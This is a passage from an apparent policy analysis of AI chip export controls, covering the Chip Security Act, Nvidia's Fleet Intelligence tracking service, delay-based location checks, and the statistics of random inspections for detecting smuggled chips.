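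The November rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required much more counting. BIS had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups and limited most countries in the middle group to about 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s. To apply this limit, BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country.

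It came with a special authorisation for data centres, which let approved operators import chips without a separate licence for each order if they accepted security conditions and reported to BIS. Companies with the broadest approval also had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Checking these percentages requires an inventory of chips by country, so the operators' reports would have given BIS regular totals for some of the world's largest fleets.

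Those reports would have fallen well short of a registry, because they would have come from the owners and left out every company that did not apply. The limits also drew strong objections from Nvidia and from countries in the middle group, for reasons mostly unrelated to record-keeping. The rule was the only part of BIS's regulations that would have required operators to report totals on a continuing basis, and it is now gone. The Chip Security Act would replace that requirement with an optional record.

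### Approvals and deliveries

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that show the approval of 879,868 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The figure is precise because each licence names a quantity, but it counts chips approved, which may differ from the number in China.

An approval lets an exporter ship up to a certain number of chips. The buyer may order fewer, the maker may have none to spare, or either government may change its position. BIS licences usually last several years, so chips approved in May 2026 could arrive in 2028, if they arrive at all. Two suppliers might also hold licences to fill the same order.

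Nvidia's recent results show how far apart the two figures can be. Eastland reports that the company earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. It has since told investors to expect no revenue from the country and has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip that it could ship there under licence. At an assumed price of $20,000 per chip:

879,868 chips × $20,000 ≈ $17.6 billion approved

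$2.4 billion ÷ $20,000 = 120,000 chips sold in the quarter

On that assumption, the approved chips were worth about seven times one quarter's sales. This comparison is rough because the quarter began after the six months that the licences cover, Nvidia may have delivered chips earlier in the year, other companies may hold some of the licences, and the real prices are not public. It still shows that the number of chips approved is not a reliable estimate of the number delivered.

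If every approved chip were as powerful as an H100, the 879,868 chips would make up about 6 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the start of 2026. A treaty inspector who recorded them all under China based on the licences alone could therefore seriously overcount China's chips. Waiting for confirmed delivery before recording any would undercount them by leaving out chips in transit. A registry that lists chips as in transit until the buyer confirms delivery would avoid both errors.

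The records are still useful because they show the maximum number of chips that could have been lawfully delivered under those licences and list companies whose sites an inspector could visit. If a later count in China found more chips of a licensed model than the licences allowed, the excess would have to come from older stock or smuggling, though a count below the maximum would prove very little.

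### Backdoors, kill switches and feasibility

Opponents of the Act argue mainly that chip tracking may not work and may make chips less secure. According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, was among the bill's opponents. Rehman assumes that the association's pressure lengthened the deadlines but offers no evidence.

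The argument that the bill's tracking requirements are infeasible is now much weaker. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the requirements were technically doable. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but Nvidia's public actions also suggest that tracking is feasible. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software can track processors' locations for government audits.

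Feasibility also depends on the version of the bill. A duty to verify the location of every exported chip within 180 days was demanding in May 2025. The later drafts accept a periodic inventory, which companies have always been able to carry out. The sponsors answered the feasibility objection by adding audits and certificates, but this made the minimum requirement much less informative.

Nvidia has been more consistent about security. In an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden way to control a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will eventually find, and that a single built-in control puts every customer at risk at once. He rejected the comparison with phone-finding features because the phone's owner can turn them off.

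Reber's main precedent was the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held a copy of each device's key so it could listen to calls when legally authorized. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the government's access, and few customers wanted one. Security specialists often cite Clipper as evidence that governments should not require special access to other people's equipment.

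The precedent fits a kill switch better than a location check. Somebody who stole the means to disable Nvidia's chips could shut down hospitals, banks and AI companies at once. Breaking into a location service would reveal where chips are, which is a smaller but real harm, and might allow the intruder to make false reports. The software that answers the checks adds another risk because it runs on the customer's server and communicates with an outside party. A flaw in it could let an intruder into the server, even if its designers never intended to control anything.

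The sponsors have replied largely through the bill's text. Since July 2025, the drafts have stated that the Act does not direct Commerce to require special location hardware, or to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that might hinder a chip's functioning. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga describes the bill as a way to spread the best existing security practices and credits technical help from the administration and comments from industry.

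These assurances are limited. The clause on kill switches does not direct Commerce to require one, but it does not forbid Commerce from doing so, so it answers Reber less fully than a plain prohibition would have. The June amendment also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export control law, and an official who wanted a kill switch might look for authority there. The July 2025 redraft protected chips from mechanisms that "undermine" their cybersecurity, but the amendment protects them only from mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" it.

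A registry would also work just as well if kill switches were prohibited. To keep an entry correct, officials need to know which chip it describes, who has the chip and where it is, but they don't need to be able to turn it off. Supporters of a registry can accept most of Nvidia's case against kill switches and still ask for serial numbers, confirmed sales and inspections, none of which requires new software in the chip.

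Foreign customers may be harder to reassure than American security specialists. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to calls in Washington for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A buyer in the Gulf or South-East Asia might prefer a Chinese chip that does not report to the American government. This worry explains why the drafts repeatedly refer to competitiveness and let the Commerce Department waive the requirements.

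The administration's position was unclear for much of 2026. Huizenga thanked it for technical assistance in March, and in July *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that the administration had not yet taken a public view. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed the Chip Security Act and two related bills. Eastland reports that a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia, with White House support, had already got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package in 2025.

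Scott consented in December, on the day his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the measure as tagging every chip that leaves the country so that officials can tell where it goes. None of the public drafts since July 2025 would guarantee that level of tracking. If the final text resembles them, Commerce could meet its obligations with periodic inventories for some buyers and company certificates for others. Officials would then have continuous information only about the chips for which Commerce chose to require location checks.

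## Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip's signature alone does not prove its location, because the holder can forward the random number to a chip elsewhere. But forwarding takes time, so a server can measure the delay and calculate the maximum distance to the chip. Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. The later drafts of the Chip Security Act accept this "ping" as a way to check on exported chips.

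### How the check works

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km a millisecond. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds:

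8 ms ÷ 2 = 4 ms each way

4 ms × 200 km per ms = 800 km

The chip is therefore no more than 800 km from the server. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and signing takes up some of the 8 milliseconds. Radio signals travel at almost 300 km a millisecond, so an official who suspected the holder of using a radio link would set the limit at 1,200 km.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so an 8-millisecond reply rules out the mainland at either speed. But a circle with a radius of 800 km covers about 2 million square kilometres, including all of Peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. If the chip also replies within 9 milliseconds to a second server in Bangkok, about 1,430 km from Singapore, it must be within 900 km of Bangkok as well as 800 km of Singapore. Only about 170,000 square kilometres around the Thai–Malaysian border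 satisfy both limits. That is a twelfth of the first area, but it includes parts of both countries, and more servers nearby would be needed to determine which one the chip is in. This method can show that a chip is not in China much more easily than it can show that the chip is in the building named in the registry.

A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's distance. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be 3,000 km away or in the next street behind a congested network. The holder can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows, so somebody with a smuggled chip in Shanghai can make it look farther from Singapore than it is, but not nearer. Congestion also only adds time, so the server should send many challenges and use the fastest reply. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a fixed allowance for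 congestion will cause false alarms because congestion keeps changing.

Some systems try to estimate a machine's position instead of only setting limits on where it could be. They must also interpret slow replies, which gives dishonest participants more opportunity to mislead them. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) presents a system built to tolerate some participants who exaggerate distances. In its basic tests, the system located internet addresses to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. That would be accurate enough to identify the right country in most of the world, but the tests did not involve AI chips or smugglers.

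### What the method needs

The private key has to stay inside the chip, because another machine with a copy could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access might be able to extract a key. They propose recognising each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs. Nobody has yet shown that such fingerprints stay distinct across millions of chips or stay the same as a chip ages.

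The servers also have to be close to the chips, especially near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, to show that the chip isn't in China. A chip that needed 3 milliseconds to sign could never pass this test, even in the same room as the server. The official also has to trust the servers' clocks and their stated positions. Using several servers run by different organisations limits the damage one dishonest or faulty server can do.

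Finally, the chip must be switched on, connected to the internet and running software that can respond to location checks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that chips would need a firmware update for this. Some laboratories and most military sites keep sensitive machines offline, so officials would have to inspect those chips in person.

A server network is cheap compared with the chips it checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that setting one up and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 each. According to the paper, the method should work better alongside a central chip registry, which would give the servers a list of chips to contact and the expected location of each.

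### The CSET comparison

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the available methods in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about the results. The study reviewed five kinds of method:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
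- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which uses satellite signals, the networks a chip connects to, or pings.

CSET judged each location method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four tests. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. This standard is stricter than the one in later drafts of the Chip Security Act, which would also accept company certificates. CSET would let companies choose any method that passes all four tests, so a better one could qualify later.

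The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use pings for routine checks, supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

This result is plausible because a second ping costs almost nothing, while a second inspection costs as much as the first. Ten million simulations can show that a result holds across many assumptions about smuggling, but not which assumptions are right. Nobody knows how many smugglers would disconnect their chips, or how often officials would follow up when a chip stopped responding. Feldgoise himself told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations.

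He also set a modest goal for location checks, which was to give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter, and he doesn't expect any enforcement system to stop it completely. Even a list of a few hundred suspicious chips would be useful to an agency as short of staff as BIS. A treaty inspector would need more, because a state could pass every location check while keeping undeclared chips elsewhere.

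### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia already has software that could supply part of such a system. In December 2025, it announced the product now called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described it as an optional service for spotting overheating, errors and wasted capacity, and stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware. The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants.

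The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reads data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud but cannot change the server's settings. Its source code is public, so customers can check what it sends. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the items, which include:

- the serial number, model and unique software identifier of each GPU;
- the server's name and its public and private internet addresses;
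- firmware and driver versions;
- temperature, power use and memory errors;
- how busy each part of the GPU is.

The list includes the serial number, the model and the date of the last report, which would be useful in a registry, but not the chip's legal owner or the tenant using it. More surprisingly, it also omits coordinates and the round-trip time to a server, which a delay-based check would need.

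Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* does describe one kind of location record, but customers create it themselves by grouping their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country. A new machine is "unassigned" until somebody puts it in a zone. If an owner moved a server from Johor to another country without changing its zone, the dashboard would still list it under Johor. The server's public internet address might reveal the move, but it is weaker evidence than a timed reply because it depends on how the owner has arranged the network.

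Press reports describe a stronger check. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) relays a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia's technology could estimate which country a chip is in from its response time to Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also describes a method based on network delay. Nvidia may therefore have a working delay-based check that its public data list leaves out. Until Nvidia publishes how the check works, an outsider cannot tell whether it sets a firm limit on how far the chip can be from a server or only makes an estimate that a dishonest holder could shift.

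### What Nvidia attests

Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre chips, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper chip, has a device key, but an official using this service would have to rely on the serial number that the holder's server reports. The service does not support older chips such as the A100.

For the two newer generations, the chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and the agent collects them. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it. A pass shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with unaltered firmware. It does not establish the chip's location, so a chip in a Chinese warehouse with an internet connection could in principle pass too.

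The customer sees the results on a dashboard and can download an inventory as a spreadsheet. Nvidia stores the data on its own cloud for 365 days by default, a period customers can change. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. BIS has no publicly described live feed of this data. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* describes a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products during BIS audits.

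That arrangement has two weaknesses as a government record. A year of data is not enough to reconstruct a chip's history; by comparison, exporters must keep their sales records for five years. A downloaded spreadsheet is also easy to edit, so an auditor should ask Nvidia for the original data rather than accept the customer's copy.

### The requirement of November 2026

Nvidia made the service compulsory for some customers in two steps. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Richard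 Rudometkin, an executive at the reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs.

A neocloud in Malaysia can still delete the agent without stopping its chips, but it may then lose its supply of new ones. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalty or enforcement procedure published by Nvidia, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a method for verifying location during audits.

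Nvidia stated that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The best available comparison is Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of 15 million H100 equivalents for the whole world:

100,000 ÷ 15,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

The two figures use different units, because newer GPUs count as more than one H100. If every covered GPU were a B200, which has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, the share would be about 1.5 per cent. Epoch AI's total also includes other companies' chips. If Nvidia made two-thirds of the stock, roughly its share of shipments in late 2025, the service would cover between 1 and 2.3 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. The stock has also grown since January. For comparison, Nvidia says that a single planned American supercomputer, Solstice, will contain 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

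The share of GPUs held by neoclouds outside the United States matters most for smuggling. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia's announcement gives no total for calculating it. Coverage could rise quickly once the requirement takes effect, because foreign neoclouds are the customers most likely to need Nvidia's approval for their next order.

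The new requirement will do little about chips that have already been smuggled, because the people holding them have no reason to install the agent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide because most of the evidence comes from cases that investigators happened to uncover, but even the low end exceeds the equivalent of 100,000 B200s.

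### What a missing reply means

Officials would have to treat different results differently.

| Result | What it suggests | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, fast reply | The chip is within the permitted area | Update the date of the last check |
| Valid signature, slow reply | The chip works, but its location is uncertain | Repeat the check from nearer servers |
| Valid signature, fast reply to a server in the wrong region | The chip, or a copy of its key, has moved | Investigate immediately |
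| Invalid signature | A software fault, a revoked certificate or an impostor | Ask for a repair, then inspect |
| No reply | Nothing definite about location | Check the registry's status field and contact the holder |

Most missing replies will be innocent. Suppose that officials check 100,000 honestly held chips and 1 per cent are offline because of repairs, power cuts or network faults:

100,000 × 1% = 1,000 chips to follow up

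If the holders of 100 smuggled chips disconnect them, a total of 1,100 chips will fail to respond. If officials penalised the holder of every such chip, they would be acting on a false alarm in 1,000 cases, or 91 per cent.

Waiting reduces the number of false leads. If nine in ten of the honest chips are back online a week later, 100 honest chips and 100 smuggled ones remain silent, so half of the remaining leads are real. But waiting also gives the smugglers another week. A shorter deadline would suit a chip in a large data centre with permanent staff, and a longer one would suit a university that closes for the summer.

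A registry would make the follow-up much easier. It would list some of the silent chips as stored, in transit or under repair, and officials could check those claims separately. It would also group chips by site. The 1,000 silent chips would fill 125 eight-chip servers, and a single power failure might explain several hundred of them. An official could resolve those cases with one telephone call and a report from the electricity company. Eight chips that went silent at a reseller two days after delivery would deserve more attention than 800 that went silent at a flooded data centre.

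### What a location check leaves out

Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argued in May 2025. The processors that Tencent reportedly rents in the Osaka area would pass every check, because they are where they should be.

The objection is sound, but it is a stronger reason to add other checks than to abandon this one. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify, and a ping addresses only location.

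### When the seller keeps the record

Nvidia can start a record more easily than a government. It knows the serial numbers, runs the attestation service and can refuse to sell to a customer that will not enrol. None of this requires a new law. BIS would have to write rules, hire staff and ask Nvidia for most of the same information.

Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be policing. It might lose a large buyer if it checked strictly, while leniency would do it little harm unless the government found out. The company decides who must enrol, how long a chip may go without contact and when a problem is serious enough to report. It could also relax those rules without asking Congress. Representative Brian Mast, a critic of the company, said after hearing its general counsel testify on 2 December that Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video-game chip company, according to KIOS's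 *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He was referring to its past controls, not the new ones.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for possible smuggling, illustrates the difficulty of checking where chips are. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had counted every one of its GPUs there, according to Tom's Hardware. On 3 December he told senators that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after it could not complete some inspections of shipments, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Huang's two statements may be compatible if the count and the incomplete inspections concerned different chips or dates,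 but outsiders cannot tell because Nvidia has not published the records.

Huang also told the senators that the smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia has less influence after each of those sales. It can set conditions for a neocloud that wants next year's chips, but it has no contract with someone who buys eight used H100s from a bankrupt reseller. A government can require that buyer to register, at least within its own territory. It can also require the same information from AMD and other makers, whose chips Nvidia's service does not monitor.

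Privacy is another reason to keep the location record separate from Nvidia's service. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location check needs far less information than chip companies already gather about their customers. Fleet Intelligence, for example, records how hard each GPU is working, which would be valuable information to a rival AI developer. A registry needs only the chip's identifier, the time of the check and the result.

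BIS could use Nvidia's technology without relying entirely on Nvidia's judgement. It could run its own servers, or pay an independent body to run them, and check each chip's signature against Nvidia's published certificates. Nvidia would still have to certify the keys honestly, but it would no longer decide which chips that failed to respond were reported to officials. Foreign customers might object to sending replies directly to the American government, and some might accept a server run by their own government instead. BIS would then have to decide how far to trust that government's timing measurements.

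## Inspections, random samples and stock accounts

Remote checks work only on chips that are switched on, connected to the internet and new enough to sign a message. Inspectors have to check the rest in person. No government could inspect millions of chips every year, but a fairly small random sample can show whether a large share of a registry's entries is false.

### How an inspection works

An inspection tests whether an entry describes a real, working chip at the stated place. It could work as follows.

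1. The registry draws entries at random, by a method that owners cannot predict.
2. The inspector tells the site about the visit a day or less in advance and hands over the list of chips only on arrival.
3. The operator shows the inspector the rack and server that hold each chip.
4. The inspector reads the identifier. A newer chip signs a fresh random number with its device key. For an older chip, the inspector connects trusted equipment and compares the fused number with the label and the circuit board.
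5. The inspector unplugs the server from the network and runs a short calculation whose normal speed on that model is known.
6. The inspector looks for tampering, such as a broken seal, and records the result. The operator has a few days to explain any missing chip.

Step 5 includes a calculation because a casing with the right label may be a dummy. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British security institute, mentions non-functional replica servers shown to inspectors while the real chips go elsewhere. Unplugging the network stops a replica from passing the calculation to a real chip in another building. It also interrupts the customer's work, so the operator has to move that work to another server first, as large data centres already do when hardware fails.

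Shavit wants physical inspections even for chips that can sign messages. He argues that somebody with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features, but that most such attacks leave damage an inspector can see. An operator that doesn't want inspectors in its building could instead remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

Scheduled visits are weaker than unannounced ones because a dishonest owner can bring chips back for the day. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make both kinds. BIS usually notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a check, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* adds that the letter to the company names the transactions being checked, so the owner knows which goods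 to have ready.

BIS can put a company that refuses a check on its Unverified List without having to prove wrongdoing. Listing makes exporting to the company harder. If the host government then blocks the check for another 60 days, which is long enough to empty a data centre, BIS starts proceedings to add the company to the Entity List.

### How many entries to check

Suppose a registry has N entries, of which m are false, and an inspector checks n entries at random. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a things.

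Chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^n

If m of the registry's N entries are false, each random check has a chance of 1 − m/N of landing on a true entry, so the chance that all n checks land on true entries is approximately (1 − m/N)^n. This is nearly exact when the sample is a small part of the registry.

For 100,000 entries:

1,000 false (1%): 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

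100 false (0.1%): 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

The number of random checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry is roughly three divided by the share of entries that are false. If 1 per cent are false, about 300 checks are enough, whether the registry has 100,000 entries or ten million. But a treaty inspector cares about the number of missing chips rather than their share. The 10,000 chips in the smaller of Barnett's training runs would be one in 1,500 of a world stock of 15 million, so the same chance of finding at least one of them would take about 4,500 checks.

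If all 300 checks succeed, an official can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the entries are false. In a registry of 100,000, several hundred chips could still be missing. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every false entry. If replicas fooled the inspector half the time, the sample would have to be twice as large.

Honest mistakes cause more trouble. The cloud company that forgot to report a year of warranty swaps had about 51 wrong entries out of 1,024, so a sample of 60 would almost certainly include at least one. An official who treated every wrong entry as evidence of smuggling would accuse most large owners. A more useful measure is the number of entries still wrong after the owner has had a chance to produce the replacement chip and the paperwork for the old one.

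### False entries at one site

Smugglers usually take many chips from the same site, so inspectors who visit only a few sites may miss them. Suppose that 100,000 registered chips are spread evenly over 100 data centres, and that one owner has secretly sold all 1,000 chips at one of them. A random sample of 300 entries would have a 95 per cent chance of catching this, but the inspectors would have to visit about 95 sites. To travel less, they could pick ten sites at random and check 30 chips at each. They would still plan 300 checks, but would have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting the empty data centre.

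Sampling by site fixes this. Three checks at each of the 100 sites also total 300, and they are certain to expose the empty site. If the owner had sold only half of the 1,000 chips there, three checks would have an 87.5 per cent chance of finding a false entry. If it had sold 100, the chance would be only 27 per cent, and inspectors would need 29 checks at that site to raise it to 95 per cent. They should therefore visit as many sites as they can and check more chips wherever they have grounds for suspicion.

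The same problem exists inside a data centre. Once a server is offline, checking all eight of its chips takes little extra time. But a smuggler usually takes the whole server, so checking all eight gives little more information than checking one.

### Shavit's sampling scheme

Shavit designed his directory of chip owners largely as a list for inspectors to sample from. Governments would monitor the factories and track wafers and dies from holder to holder, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's number to that owner. Inspectors would then carry out random inspections both to check the directory and to look for forbidden training.

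The second part requires each chip to occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it is training. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that worked on a forbidden run for a month would have about a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. The inspector needs to find only one chip that holds a snapshot from the run. The sampling formula stays the same, except that m/N becomes the share of chips used in the run multiplied by the chance that such a chip holds a snapshot.

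GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would take about 10 H100s a year to train. Hidden among 1,000 H100s, that is 1 per cent of the chips:

1% × 95% = 0.95%

ln(1 − 0.90) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 240 checks a year for a 90% chance of detection

Shavit's own figures, for runs of three sizes, are as follows. The larger two are projections of what bigger models would need.

| Computing operations in the run | Checks a year, 1,000 H100s | Checks a year, 100,000 H100s | Checks a year, 10 million H100s |
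|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are much easier to catch because they use more chips. The last column matters most for a treaty because several owners could each lend a few chips to one run. A sample of any one owner's chips would then be unlikely to reveal the run, so an international inspector would have to treat the world's chips as one stock.

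Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could do this for runs of about 10^25 operations. He assumed there were ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. Epoch AI's estimate for January 2026 is half that much computing power, so his formula gives about 116 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

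Staffing the scheme is easier than meeting its technical requirements. It needs firmware that takes the snapshots and a reliable way to match a snapshot to an honest account of the training. Shavit presents the matching as an open research problem. A registry could begin by checking that each chip exists and is where it should be, which requires neither the firmware nor the matching.

### The CNAS proposal

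Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald used the same arithmetic in a plan for BIS in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. BIS would start a registry of exported AI chips by making reports a condition of export licences that it would normally approve. Owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip.

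Every two weeks BIS would draw chips at random. To keep costs down, owners would post them at short notice to one of 30 American trade offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip's identifier, look for tampering, examine the package's receipts to see where it came from, and return the chip within a day or two. BIS could lend the owner a replacement. If a chip didn't arrive, BIS could investigate its present and past owners, inspect the site or temporarily block further exports to the owner.

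The paper set out to detect the loss of 10,000 chips from an exported stock of 1 million, with 90 per cent confidence:

ln(1 − 0.90) ÷ ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000) ≈ 229 checks

BIS would need about 460 checks a year to have that confidence in every six-month period. The paper rounds this up to one chip in every 2,000 each year, which is 500 checks for 1 million chips and 5,000 for 10 million. It estimates that data centres already replace 10 to 100 times as many GPUs because of ordinary hardware failures.

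Nearly all of the cost is fixed. Thirty-three staff at $300,000 each would cost $9.9 million a year, and equipment and replacement chips would add $0.9 million. Each inspection would add $200. The programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, so the cost per inspection would fall from about $22,000 to $2,400. A pilot that borrowed BIS's existing inspectors could cost less than $1 million.

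The proposal's weakness is that owners would mail in their chips for inspection. BIS would check only one chip in 2,000 each year, so a smuggler holding 10,000 registered chips in China would receive about five requests a year. The paper assumes that returning a chip from China in time would be impractical or easy to detect, but this seems doubtful when a courier could carry five modules on a flight. CSET also found mail-in inspections less secure than visits. Inspectors could avoid this problem by visiting in person and naming the chips only on arrival, though visits cost more. The proposal would also exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer while they remained a small part of the market, so chips resold one server at a time would drop out of the programme.

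*How to Enforce the Chip Ban*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made a similar case for random checks. It proposed 5,000 inspections a year in the hope of both catching and deterring smugglers. By 2025 Grunewald and Fist had changed their emphasis. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) recommends that BIS require notice of every export, reexport and change of ownership, and that chip designers add software-based location checks. None of its six recommendations is a random inspection programme.

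In 2023 they guessed that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would reach China that year, but their estimate for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. If 140,000 chips were missing from a registry of, say, 3 million, 50 checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding one. But officials would learn little, since they already believe that smuggling is widespread. They need to know which chips are missing and who sold them, and a small sample can give only a few examples.

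### What BIS can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. These checks cover everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and the report has no separate count for AI chips.

Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had only 12 of these officers in June 2025, when it asked for money to raise that to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). For fiscal 2027 it has asked for 40 more officers abroad, in a budget request of $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Coverage has been thinnest where chip smuggling is most common. The Heritage Foundation's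 *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a single officer responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) suggests that more officers would not be enough. It examined all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024, when 9.35 million exports went there. Ninety-nine were still open in BIS's case system. Twenty-three of those checks had never taken place, and most of the other 76 were waiting for staff to rate the results, half of them for more than a year. For 13 checks with bad or inconclusive results, BIS had not put the Chinese companies on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the system cannot send reminders. BIS accepted the recommendations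 and has since acted on the 13 cases.

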